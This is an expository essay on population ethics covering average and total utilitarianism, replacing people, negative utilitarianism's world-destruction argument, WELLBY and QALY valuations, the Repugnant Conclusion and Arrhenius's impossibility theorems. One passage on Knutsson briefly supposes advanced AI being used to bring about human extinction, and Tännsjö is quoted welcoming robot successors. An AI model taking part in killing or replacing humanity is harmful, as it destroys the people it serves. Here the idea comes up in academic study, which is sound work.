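The killing raises the average from 990 to 1,000 in each of the last 40 years, so anyone who averages across people at each moment and then adds up the moments must approve of it. But if we add up the welfare in each life first and then average over everyone who has ever lived, the tenth person still counts. The killing then only cuts the value of that person's life from 72,000 to 36,000, which lowers the average.

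Averaging welfare over whole lives creates a problem with births instead. In Hurka's example, lives so far have contained 100,000 units of welfare on average, and a change in the climate will reduce future lives to 90,000. Every further birth would lower the average, so maximising the average would require humanity to die out. Adding up yearly averages avoids this conclusion, because a year with nobody alive adds nothing to the total.

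The last two versions in the table also average over time. Averaging welfare per year lived gives no reason to kill someone who has always had 900 units a year, but it gives a reason to kill someone who has had 1,000 a year until now and will have 900 from now on. Averaging the yearly averages favours killing people whose welfare is below average, and it favours letting humanity die out if the future will be a little worse than the past.

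Hurka named Meade, Nozick and Peter Singer among the writers who said that "average utilitarianism" requires killing people below the average, as if there were only one such theory. Hurka acknowledged that some of them may have meant another version, which counts only future people and times and also favours these killings.

Where the objection does apply, one killing leads to more. Killing the least happy people raises the average, so other people then fall below it. Wolff observes in *Mean, Mode and Median Utilitarianism* that only the ecstatic are left in the end. Maximising the median doesn't help, because removing people from the bottom raises the median too.

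Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, defends a version designed to avoid both problems. It takes the average lifetime welfare of everyone born in a given year and adds up the averages for all years. An early death lowers the person's lifetime welfare, and so the average for their year of birth, unless the rest of their life would have been bad for them. On this view, there is also no reason to let humanity die out, since each new generation with good lives adds to the sum.

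We should count each life only once. Suppose one person lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90. A second, born in the same year, will either live to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 50 or die at 70 with 48. If we counted each life in every year it lasted, the early death would raise the sum of the yearly averages from 5,600 to 5,730, because the average would be 90 in the last ten years. If we count lives only in the year of birth, the early death lowers that year's average from 70 to 69.

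### When killing raises the total

On the total view, painlessly killing someone changes total welfare by:

R + E − V

- *V* is the welfare that the rest of the person's life would contain.
- *R* is the welfare of anyone who comes into existence because of the death.
- *E* is the effect on everyone else.

If we leave *E* aside for now, killing a person raises the total only if the rest of their life would be worse than neutral (*V* is negative) or if a replacement would have more welfare than the person loses (*R* is larger than *V*). A person can be less happy than others without meeting either condition.

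The philosopher Richard Henson argued in 1971 that the first condition would still require killing a great many people. Ebert (2016) sets out his argument in *The Wrongness of Killing*. If someone will have more pain than pleasure from now on, *V* is negative, which is worse than the zero assigned to death. Utilitarians ought therefore to kill that person merely to prevent moderate unhappiness, provided nobody would miss them too much. Henson assumed that half of people have more pleasure than pain ahead of them, and called this optimistic.

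L. W. Sumner replied that utilitarians have to compare all the available options, and asked why they shouldn't make the person happy instead. Suppose someone faces 20 years with a welfare of −2 a year, or −40 in all. Killing them would raise the total to 0, but a treatment that raised their welfare to 3 a year would bring it to 60.

The reply works when help is cheap. Suppose the treatment costs money that would otherwise produce 150 units of welfare for other people. The options then compare as follows:

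| Option | The unhappy person | Other people | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat them | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Leave them alone and spend the money elsewhere | −40 | 150 | 110 |
| Kill them and spend the money elsewhere | 0 | 150 | 150 |

Treatment is by far the best option for the unhappy person, but killing produces the largest sum of welfare. Some people also can't be helped, however much is spent on them. Ebert imagines Susan, who has a few miserable months to live and a rare disease for which no palliative care works, so Sumner's reply doesn't apply to her. She wants to go on living and would resist anyone who tried to kill her.

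### Replacing people

The second condition can also apply to happy people. Someone with 30 years left at a welfare of 6 a year has 180 units ahead of them, while a newborn who will live 80 years at the same level has 480. If the child can exist only if the adult dies, the exchange is better on the total view. If another child would take the adult's place in 30 years anyway, killing the adult only brings the replacement forward, which raises the total only if the newcomer has more welfare per year. Edgeworth sought the same kind of exchange without killing anyone, through his proposals about who should have children.

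Philosophers have mostly discussed replacement in connection with farm animals. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote, "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." Meat-eaters cause one pig's death but also the next pig's life. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, accepts that this argument follows from the total view, which treats sentient beings as if they were receptacles for something valuable, so that it doesn't matter if one breaks as long as we can pour its contents into another without spilling.

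Singer points out that the argument can't justify factory farming, since the animals' lives seem to be worse than no life at all. It also can't be limited to animals. Suppose parents could order a clone of each child, altered so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's. The clones would live happily apart from everyone else until someone painlessly killed them for their organs. Selling the organs would pay for new clones. Anyone who thinks pigs are replaceable, and doesn't favour humans merely for being human, seems to have no grounds to object to this.

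Singer tried to protect self-aware people who want to go on living by appealing to *preference utilitarianism*, which counts satisfied preferences rather than pleasure. Killing such people thwarts a preference that a pig may not have. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, the preferences of a newly created person should be able to outweigh it too.

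Singer answered that creating a preference is like entering a debit in a ledger, and satisfying it cancels the debit. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. A replacement's satisfied preferences would then have no net value, and could not make up for thwarting the victim's desire to live. But everyone dies with some desires unsatisfied, so every life would leave a debit, and it would be better if nobody were born. To avoid this conclusion, Singer also counted goods such as happiness that don't depend on preferences.

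McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that this addition removes the protection. Suppose killing someone loses 100 units of happiness and thwarts a desire to live that counts for 200, while each new person would have 100 units of happiness and leave a debit of 20. Four new people would contribute 320, which is more than the 300 lost. Singer could block this by saying that no amount of happiness can outweigh a thwarted preference, but then happiness could not justify having children either. The objection seems decisive, though Singer has since abandoned preference utilitarianism for hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain.

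Singer's original aim was narrower than a complete ban on replacing people. In a reply to commentators published by the National Humanities Center (2011), he explained that creating another being with an equally good life does not make up for killing someone who wants to live. He did not claim to have shown that a much better replacement could never do so.

Singer also drew on an example of Parfit's. One pregnant woman could take a pill to cure a defect in her fetus. Another woman, not yet pregnant, will have a child with the same defect unless she waits three months to conceive, in which case she will have a different child. Most people think it would be as wrong for the second woman to do nothing as for the first, which suggests that benefits to possible people can matter as much as benefits to actual ones. McMahan replies that the same number of children is born whatever the women do,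 whereas replacement is a choice between continuing one life and starting another. Few people would think it as important to create someone who will live to 60 as to save a 20-year-old who will then live to 80, although each choice provides 60 more years of life.

### Killing everyone

Negative utilitarians think that only suffering matters morally, so we should make the sum of suffering as small as possible. The best-known objection, which Ingemar Hedenius and then R. N. Smart published in the 1950s, is that the surest way to end suffering is to kill everyone. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that traditional utilitarians, who subtract suffering from happiness, face objections at least as bad, and sets out five cases.

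Two are objections to negative utilitarianism:

- *Elimination.* Someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth. It would be right to do so.
- *Paradise with Suffering.* The world has become a paradise, but it would contain some suffering if it continued, perhaps only mild and brief. It would be right to kill everyone in it.

The other three are objections to traditional utilitarianism:

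- *Traditional Utilitarian Elimination.* If life continues, future suffering will outweigh future happiness. It would be right to kill everyone painlessly.
- *Suboptimal Earth.* Someone can kill everyone and replace us with new beings, such as genetically modified animals or sentient machines, who will have slightly more welfare in total. It would be right to do so.
- *Suboptimal Paradise.* Nobody suffers at all, but someone can kill everyone and replace them with beings who will have slightly more welfare. This would be right too.

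In the third case, the people who die need not be unhappy, as long as later generations would be miserable. The next table shows how the two theories can disagree about replacement.

| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New beings replace everyone | 1,500 | 300 | 1,200 |

A traditional utilitarian prefers the last outcome and a negative utilitarian prefers the second. But if killing everyone without replacing them were impossible, the negative utilitarian would let us live, because the new beings would suffer more.

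Negative utilitarianism may still seem the more dangerous theory, since it would recommend killing everyone in more situations, but Knutsson replies that it is unclear how to count possible situations. Knutsson also argues that killing to prevent something terrible is less objectionable than killing to produce more happiness, citing our attitudes to euthanising injured animals or shooting an attacker. This argument is fair for a world full of torture, but much less convincing for Paradise with Suffering, where a negative utilitarian would kill billions of people who love their lives to prevent a few headaches.

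Knutsson goes further and denies that the victims have any positive welfare to lose. On this view, what we call pleasure is just the absence of anything unpleasant. Someone who accepted that would see much less wrong with killing people in paradise. Most people believe they have had experiences that were better than neutral, and Knutsson concedes that the disagreement may rest on basic judgements about how to describe such experiences.

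In practice, killing everyone might be a bad way to reduce suffering. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer in our place, and if all sentient life on Earth died, it might evolve again. Knutsson thinks advanced AI is one of the more feasible means of human extinction, but it might then create vast numbers of suffering beings elsewhere. A traditional utilitarian would also have to worry that the AI might not create the happy replacements. Knutsson concludes that the two theories are about equally likely to imply that everyone should be killed in the real world. That may be right, but both estimates are very uncertain and shouldn't reassure supporters of either theory.

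### Side effects, rules and rights

Utilitarians have several ways to explain why we shouldn't kill people even when *R* − *V* is positive. The most familiar appeals to *E*, the effect on everyone else. Family and friends grieve, and anyone who learns that unhappy people are being killed may fear being next. If this fear lowered each person's welfare by 0.01 units in a country of ten million, the policy would have to produce gains of more than 100,000 units to be worthwhile.

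This is a strong argument against any public policy of killing. It is weaker against a secret killing, and it does not apply in Knutsson's cases, where nobody survives to grieve or be afraid. Ebert also thinks it gives the wrong reason. Surely the main objection to killing someone should concern the person killed, but this argument relies on the effects on others. Suppose Susan's remaining months are worth −5 and her death would cause grief worth −20. On the utilitarian view, killing her is wrong only because of the grief, and her bleak future counts in favour of killing her. If she had no friends to mourn her, the view would favour killing her.

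Utilitarians can point to the victim's loss when the victim's life is going well. Killing someone with 40 years left at 6 units a year destroys 240 units of welfare. But it follows that killing someone with 40 years left at 1 unit a year is only a sixth as bad. Most people disagree. Karhu, in *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong*, quotes Dworkin's remark that most people think murdering a "depressive handicapped octogenarian misanthrope" is as heinous as murdering anyone else. McMahan calls this view the Equal Wrongness Thesis. As Karhu's title suggests, not everyone accepts it. Many of us feel that death is a greater misfortune for a child than for a very old person, but one can think so and still hold that murder is equally wrong in both cases.

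Another reply is that people who try to calculate the benefits of killing will usually get them wrong. H. J. McCloskey imagined a sheriff who can stop lynchings only by framing an innocent man. The utilitarians J. J. C. Smart and R. M. Hare answered that a real sheriff could hardly know that this was the only way to stop them, and that we generally do better by following ordinary moral rules than by trying to work out the consequences each time. Likewise, someone who feels sure that another person's life is not worth living could hardly know it, and would generally do better to follow those rules.

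This is sensible practical advice. But as Knutsson argues, it doesn't change the standard of right and wrong, so killing everyone would still be right whenever it had the best results. The best rules may also differ between people. If enough welfare were at stake, it might be best for at least one dictator to be willing to kill everyone. We might also expect a utilitarian to stop following rules and calculate when so much is at stake.

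Some utilitarians accept the conclusion, at least for imaginary cases. Smart was unhappy about the sheriff but thought that any moral theory would conflict with some of our attitudes. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has written almost cheerfully of humans stepping aside for wiser and happier successors, and imagines a starry sky in which each light is "a blissful robot". Tännsjö may have in mind a gradual, peaceful replacement, which is much easier to welcome because nobody has to die early. On the total view, this difference matters only through its effects on welfare.

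McMahan thinks the only satisfactory reply is to give up pure maximisation. McMahan holds that a person's strong interest in continuing to live normally counts for much more than the reason to create someone new, but a large enough number of happy new people could still outweigh that interest. McMahan therefore adds a constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. The constraint is not absolute, so replacing a person might be permissible in extreme conditions, though McMahan expects such conditions will never arise.

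This constraint on killing seems to best explain why we may not kill Susan, since it doesn't depend on how happy she is or who would miss her. But it doesn't determine whom we should save. An agency that never kills anyone can still decide that saving unhappy people is not worth the money.

### The neutral level and whom to save

Some charity evaluators measure welfare by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. A *WELLBY*, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is one extra point on this scale for one person for one year. The Unjournal lists the Happier Lives Institute and Founders Pledge among the organisations that use WELLBYs to compare ways of helping people.

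To value a life saved in WELLBYs, an evaluator has to decide where the neutral level is. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, give this formula:

Welfare gained = Σₜ (Wₜ − N)(1 − δ)ᵗ + grief avoided

Here *Wₜ* is the person's life satisfaction in year *t*, *N* is the neutral level, and δ is a discount rate for uncertainty about the future. The table shows the value of thirty more years of life, leaving out discounting and grief.

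| Neutral level | Thirty years at 4 | Thirty years at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 (lowest survey estimate) | +103 | +193 |
| 2 | +60 | +150 |
| 2.82 (average estimate) | +35 | +125 |
| 5 | −30 | +60 |
| 6.05 (highest survey estimate) | −62 | +29 |

If the neutral level is 5, saving the less satisfied person does harm, even if it costs nothing. If it is 2, saving that person does good, but only 40% as much as saving the more satisfied person. Lowering the neutral level makes the two lives more nearly equal in value, but the happier life is always worth more.

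The grief term can reverse the first result. If the death of the person at 4 would reduce their family's wellbeing by 40 WELLBYs, saving them comes to +10, but saving someone equally unhappy with no family still comes to −30. This is not reassuring, because the decision then depends, as with Susan, on whether other people would mourn.

The neutral level also affects the choice between saving lives and improving them. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Key Ideas*, updated in November 2023, about $6,000 could buy enough mosquito nets to prevent one child's death, or provide group therapy for 95 people with depression. Suppose the child would live for another 60 years with an average life satisfaction of 4.5. With a neutral level of 0.56, saving the child is worth about 236 WELLBYs, so therapy would have to provide about 2.5 per patient to match it. With a neutral level of 2, therapy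 would have to provide about 1.6. With a neutral level of 5, any benefit from therapy would be better than saving the child.

### What the surveys found

Dupret and Plant, of the Happier Lives Institute, collected eight estimates from surveys that put the question in different ways.

| What researchers asked about | People asked | Neutral level |
|---|---|---|
| The point at which life is worse than dying | 70 in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
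| When life is no longer worth living | 79 in the UK | 1.26 |
| Trading length of life for quality | 75 in the UK | 2.00 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
| When they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably in the UK | 2.49 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.54 |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128 in the UK | 5.30 |
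| The minimum acceptable level for living another year | 101, probably in the UK | 6.05 |

The average is 2.82, or 2.58 if larger surveys count for more. But it combines answers to different questions and doesn't show which question is the right one. Someone can be more dissatisfied than satisfied and still very much want to live.

The UK Treasury's guidance on wellbeing cites the estimate of 2. Dupret and Plant advise against relying on it because the study behind it is unpublished and small. They don't recommend a single replacement, but want evaluators to show how their results change with the neutral level, as the Happier Lives Institute does in its evaluation of the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets.

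There are theoretical reasons for a neutral level of 5. It is the middle of the scale, and if welfare simply is life satisfaction, someone who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied presumably has a welfare of zero. Yet many people around the world report less than 5, and it is very hard to believe that saving their lives is bad for them. If the neutral level were 0, even a life of constant agony could not be bad. Dupret and Plant regard any number in between as somewhat ad hoc.

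They suggest that where the neutral level lies depends on what welfare is. If welfare is happiness, the midpoint of a happiness scale may be neutral, and people may expect their happiness to be neutral when their life satisfaction is roughly 2 out of 10. If welfare is a person's own judgement of their life, each of us may be able to set our own neutral level. For someone at 4 who regards 1 as neutral, thirty more years are worth +90, but an evaluator who uses 5 for everybody would record −30. Using an average neutral level can therefore count against saving people who value their own lives.

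Health services and donors already have to choose between longer lives and better ones, wherever the neutral level is, as a comment on *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* points out in reply to the objection that nobody should make such calculations. But that doesn't mean they must value an unhappy person's extra years less than a happy person's. They could give every year of wanted life the same value and use life satisfaction only to compare ways of improving lives.

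### Health years and disability

Health services more often use the *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, death counts as 0, and a year in poorer health usually falls in between. Some conditions can have negative values, meaning they count as worse than death.

Suppose two patients need the same scarce treatment and would each live ten more years with it. One has a permanent disability that gives each year a quality weight of 0.7. Saving this patient produces 7 QALYs and saving the other produces 10. A service that maximises QALYs will therefore save the patient without the disability, even if the disabled patient is just as eager to live. It would also save seven patients without the disability (70 QALYs) rather than nine with it (63 QALYs).

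This is Sen's objection applied to years of life instead of income. The disability makes someone's health worse and also lowers their priority for treatment. A QALY weight also need not match how the patient feels. A disabled person who reports a life satisfaction of 7 counts the same in WELLBYs as anyone else at 7, but can count for less in QALYs.

American law restricts this use of QALYs. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from using cost per QALY as a threshold for deciding what to cover. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which prohibits disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. Under the rule, these organisations may not deny or limit someone's care by using a measure that values extending life less because of disability.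 The rule did not ban QALYs for every purpose. In England, NICE, the body that recommends treatments to the National Health Service, routinely uses cost per QALY.

One way to avoid the discount is to count every added year as 1, whatever the patient's health, and use quality weights only for improvements during years the patient would have lived anyway. Both patients in the example then count for 10. But this method also ignores differences between treatments. If one drug gives disabled patients ten more years at 0.7 and another gives them ten more years at 0.9, both drugs score 10, although the patients have good reason to prefer the second.

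## Adding people: many poor lives, and happy lives set against wretched ones

When a happier person replaces an unhappy one, total welfare rises because someone's life goes better. The total can also rise when everyone's life goes worse, if enough people are added. Maximising the total can therefore mean choosing a vast number of poor lives, and even some terrible ones, over a smaller number of very good lives.

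### The Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, a billion lives with a welfare of 0.2 each are better than a million lives with a welfare of 100 each, because the billion have 200 million units of welfare in total and the million have only 100 million. However good the good lives are, and however close to neutral the poor ones, enough poor lives will always have the larger sum.

Parfit called this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit, 1986), he describes people who never suffer, but whose only pleasures are "muzak and potatoes". He compares their combined welfare to a vast heap of milk bottles with one drop in each. He considers the Repugnant Conclusion a better objection to the total view than Nozick's utility monster, because we can easily imagine a life that is barely worth living, and then imagine very many such lives.

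Diminishing marginal utility does not necessarily make this a practical danger. Goods do most for people who have little, but it takes a lot of goods just to bring a life up to neutral. Suppose a person with c units of goods has a welfare of √c − 3, so that everyone needs 9 units to reach zero, and there are 3,600 units to share equally. Total welfare is highest with 100 people, who have a welfare of 3 each. With 300 people, each would have only 0.46 and the total would fall from 300 to 139.

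Parfit did not think this rescues the total view. He argued that if a theory ranks a terrible outcome as the best, its supporters cannot defend it by pointing out that we are unable to bring that outcome about.

### Mere addition

Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid the conclusion, because Parfit also derived it from beliefs that most people share. His argument compares three outcomes, to which we can give numbers:

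| Outcome | Who exists | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same million at 100, and another million at 50 | 150 million |
| B | The same 2 million people, all at 80 | 160 million |

1. A+ is not worse than A. The extra people have good lives and their existence harms nobody. Parfit imagines them living in the Americas before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, so the inequality involves no injustice.
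2. B is better than A+. The worse-off people gain 30 each and the better-off people lose only 20 each, so there is more welfare and also more equality.
3. If B is better than something that is not worse than A, then B is not worse than A.

Yet most people think that B is worse than A, since everyone in it is worse off than anyone in A. Parfit called this conflict the *Mere Addition Paradox*. If we repeat the steps, each round doubles the population and lowers welfare by a fifth, so after 28 rounds there are about 268 trillion people with a welfare of 0.19 each. To conclude that this population is *better* than A, rather than just not worse, we also have to assume that any two populations are comparable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* points out.

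One might object that the original million lose in the end, since they fall from 100 to 80. Parfit replied that we can suppose A+ was the actual state of the world and never changed. It is then hard to claim that it would have been better if the worse-off group had never existed, and also hard to deny that a change to B would have been an improvement.

*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) gives a shorter version in which the original people benefit from the addition. With the numbers used earlier, the first step raises the happy million from 100 to 101 and adds 999 million people at 0.05. Everyone who exists in either outcome has reason to welcome this change. The second step moves everyone to 0.2, which raises the average from 0.15 and removes all inequality. If both steps are improvements and "better than" is transitive, a billion people at 0.2 is better than a million at 100.

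The second change takes about 101 units from each of a million people to give 0.15 to each of the others. Partial aggregationists, who refuse to add up gains that are tiny compared with the competing loss, can reject it. They would find Parfit's slower version harder to reject, because in every round each gain is larger than each loss.

People most often reject the premise that adding good lives never makes things worse. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, reports that Parfit himself came to doubt it where the added lives are barely worth living.

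### A million wretched lives

Nobody in the Repugnant Conclusion has a bad life. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) discusses a harder case, the *Very Repugnant Conclusion*, in which some people have bad lives.

| Population | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| 1 million people at −100 and 3 billion at 0.1 | −100 million + 300 million = 200 million |

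On the total view, the population with a million wretched lives is better. This remains true however badly those people suffer and however many of them there are, as long as there are enough barely worthwhile lives to outweigh their suffering. A thousand lives at 0.1 cancel out one life at −100.

This is the clearest case of sacrificing unhappy people, because the total is the same whether or not the wretched million are the people who could have been happy. Suppose a government could create three billion lives barely worth living by making a million happy people miserable. Each of the million would lose 200 units, or 200 million in all, and the new people would add 300 million. The million would get nothing in return. The new people would each gain very little, and if the government did nothing, nobody would miss that gain.

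Arrhenius notes that someone can accept the Repugnant Conclusion and reject this one by giving suffering more weight than happiness. But a fixed extra weight only raises the number of slightly happy people needed to outweigh the suffering. If suffering counts ten times as much, the wretched million count for −1 billion, and 12 billion lives at 0.1 bring the sum back up to 200 million. To rule out the exchange altogether, we have to deny that such slight benefits can add up without limit, or that they can make up for extreme suffering at all.

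### Averages and the Sadistic Conclusion

The average view avoids both conclusions in the form given above, since an average of 100 is higher than an average of 0.2. But it has a similar fault. Suppose 1,000 people each have a welfare of 50, and we can add either of two groups without affecting the original people's welfare.

| People added | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50,000 | 50 |
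| Ten at −10 | 49,900 | 49.4 |
| 500 at 40 | 70,000 | 46.7 |

On the average view, adding ten people whose lives are worse than nothing can be better than adding 500 people with good lives. Arrhenius calls this the *Sadistic Conclusion*. On the same view, adding miserable people can even be better than adding nobody. If 1,000 people have a welfare of −50, adding another 1,000 at −40 raises the average to −45 but nearly doubles the total misery. In an example of Parfit's, tyrants who torture almost everyone promise to hurt their victims' children slightly less, and the average view implies that the victims should have children.

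As a compromise, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng multiplied average welfare by a quantity that grows ever more slowly as the population rises. With *n* people, this quantity is 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹, where *k* is between 0 and 1. Arrhenius shows that Ng's formula still leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. If *k* is 0.9 and one person has a welfare of 100, adding two people at 1 gives a score of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94.

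Theodore Sider's formula avoids this by ranking everyone with a good life from best off to worst off and giving each person less weight than the one above. That makes it strongly anti-egalitarian. If each weight is 0.9 times the one before, two people at 60 score 60 + 54 = 114, but the same two at 100 and 20 score 100 + 18 = 118. Even at 62 each, they would score less than 118. Sider offered the formula only to show that certain conditions could be satisfied together, and did not recommend it.

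### Critical levels

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed subtracting a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up:

V = Σᵢ (uᵢ − α)

The *critical level*, α, is the level of welfare above which adding a person makes the world better. It is 0 on the total view and higher on critical-level views. If α is 10, the million people at 100 score 90 million and the billion at 0.2 score −9.8 billion, so the Repugnant Conclusion no longer follows.

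However, lives just above the critical level can add up in the same way. A billion people at 10.2 score 200 million, which is more than the happy million score. Whether this is repugnant depends on how good a life at 10 is. We could set α high enough that a life at that level is plainly good, but then many decent lives would count as making the world worse. With α at 10, one person at −100 scores −110 and 23 people at 5 score −115. Adding the person in agony is therefore better than adding the 23 people who are glad to be alive, which is the Sadistic Conclusion again.

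Greaves presents this as a dilemma, since raising the critical level to avoid one problem makes the other worse. Arrhenius adds another odd result. With α at 10, ten people at 4 score −60 and twenty people at 6 score −80, so the larger group ranks as worse even though its total and average welfare are higher and welfare is equal within each group.

A critical level also does little to protect the wretched million. Together with three billion people at 10.1, they score −110 million + 300 million = 190 million, so the combined population still ranks above the happy million, who score 90 million.

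### Counting only some people

Perhaps the mistake is to treat creating a happy person as a benefit. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that we want whoever exists to be happy, but are "neutral about making happy people". Views that try to capture this idea are called *person-affecting*.

The simplest interpretation is that a world with an extra person is exactly as good as the same world without them. John Broome showed that this cannot be right. We could add the same person at a welfare level of 5 or 100. If each addition left the world exactly as good as before, the two worlds would be equally good, but the person is better off at 100.

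Another approach counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. This protects the happy million from the government in the earlier example, because their losses count and the three billion extra lives do not. But the misery of extra people doesn't count either, so we could create a billion people in agony to give an existing person a slightly better life. The ranking of two outcomes can also depend on what else we could do. Suppose these are the options:

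| Option | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 90 |
| 2 | 51 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | Never exists |

If all three options are available, Ben's existence depends on our choice, so only Ann counts and option 2 is best. Without option 3, Ben will exist either way, so option 1 becomes much better than option 2. It is strange that an option nobody takes should determine whether 80 units of Ben's welfare matter.

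Many people want an asymmetry in which bad lives count against an outcome but good lives do not count in its favour. This rules out creating people in agony for a trivial benefit. But if new good lives count for nothing, adding a billion people at 90 and one person at −1 makes the world worse.

Greaves discusses two further attempts. Under the first, the best outcome is the one with the smallest total shortfall between the lives people have and the best lives they could have had. If two outcomes contain entirely different people with good lives, nobody falls short in either, so an outcome with a million people at 100 counts as no better than one with a million others at 10. Under the second, populations that contain different people cannot be compared, so a future in which everyone is blissful does not rank above one in which different people are all in hell. These views give existing people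 some protection against being sacrificed for possible ones, but they do so by leaving out differences that seem to matter a great deal.

### Arrhenius's theorems

All these views have serious faults, and Arrhenius has proved that no better formula can escape the problem. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* sets out the simplest of his results, which uses two conditions. The first is that for any group at some level of welfare, a large enough group at the next level down would be at least as good. The second is that if two groups are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the better-off group is better. If we start with a million people at welfare level 100 and go down one unit at a time, after 98 steps we have an enormous population at 2 that is at least as good as the original million. The same number of people at 3 would be better still,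 so we have reached the Repugnant Conclusion.

Later theorems use weaker conditions. The 2011 theorem has five, which in words are roughly:

- *Egalitarian Dominance.* Of two populations of the same size, one is better if everyone in it is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other.
- *General Non-Extreme Priority.* If enough people rise from barely worthwhile lives to excellent ones, this can make up for a slight loss to one other person, however badly off.
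- *Non-Elitism.* One person's slight loss can be worthwhile if it lets enough worse-off people rise to the level at which that person ends up.
- *Weak Non-Sadism.* There is some number of sufficiently bad lives that it is never better to add than any number of lives worth living.
- *Weak Quality Addition.* Whoever else exists, it is at least as good to add some number of excellent lives as to add some number of terrible lives along with any number of barely worthwhile ones.

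The last condition is slightly stronger than avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius proves that no transitive ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. The total view violates Weak Quality Addition, while the average view and views with a positive critical level violate Weak Non-Sadism. Sider's formula violates Non-Elitism, and a rule that gives absolute priority to the worst off violates General Non-Extreme Priority.

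Saying that morality is about more than producing good outcomes does not help much. Greaves points out that nearly every moral theory needs some account of which outcomes are better, and that Arrhenius has proved similar theorems about which options we ought to choose.

A writer for the Center for Reducing Suffering objects that most of the theorems assume that making happy people happier can make up for someone else's negative welfare, which the writer considers immoral. One of the conditions, General Non-Extreme Priority, does assume this when the person who loses already has a bad life. Someone who rejects that condition has to hold that no number of excellent lives could justify making a wretched person even slightly worse off.

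Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, compares many of the theorems to the puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough of them does. Similarly, there may be no sharp point at which a larger number of slightly worse lives stops making up for the loss of quality, even though it does stop somewhere. Thomas also doubts the assumption that a series of small steps connects very good lives with very bad ones. These are reasonable doubts about the proofs, but they don't supply a theory to replace the ones that failed. Thomas admits that the simple models used to show that such a view is consistent are not very promising in themselves.

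### Accepting the conclusion

Every theorem of this kind includes a condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion or something close to it, so one can escape them all by accepting that conclusion. Tännsjö (2002), in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, accepts it and thinks it is misnamed. He warns against asking which world we would like to live in. Most of us would rather be one of the happy million, but that preference leaves out the other people who would get to exist.

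Huemer also suspects that we cannot really grasp a billion lives and that we are bad at seeing how small amounts add up. We may also picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad one, when by definition it is slightly good. All this weakens the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion. It weakens our reaction to the wretched million less, because we can think their lives are terrible without misjudging anything about them.

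*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, *Utilitas*, 2021) is a joint statement by 29 philosophers and economists. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that research should give more attention to other properties of theories. They do not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and their reasons for agreeing differ. Some think the intuition against the conclusion is unreliable, while others doubt that "a life worth living" is well enough defined.

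One of their arguments is that even the average view has repugnant implications when we add people to an existing population. For example, suppose that 100 billion people have already lived, with an average welfare of 1. Adding a million people at 100 raises the average to 1.001, while adding a trillion people at 1.01 raises it to 1.009. So on the average view, adding the trillion poor lives is better. It is still better if we also add a million people at −100, since the average remains about 1.009.

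The statement makes it harder to dismiss the total view just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. But the statement takes no position on the Very Repugnant Conclusion, so one can accept it and still require a theory to avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

### Suffering that nothing outweighs

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, explores the possibility that some lives are so bad that no amount of happiness for other people can make up for them. He derives this from two main premises:

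- Some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- However many good lives we add, adding enough lives that are only just not worth living will make the result worse than adding nobody.

The argument also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that the ranking is transitive, and that people who are unaffected by a choice make no difference to it. It then goes as follows:

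1. Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than some number of slightly bad lives, say a million. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and so on up to ten billion tortured lives. That contradicts the premise about torture, so even one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
2. Take any number of happy lives. Enough slightly bad lives would outweigh them.
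3. A single tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so it outweighs the happy lives too.

This rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion, but its implication is hard to accept. If even one future person will have a tortured life, it would be better if nobody new ever existed, however happy everyone else would be. Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion. He notes that we could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it, and that a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself determine what we should do.

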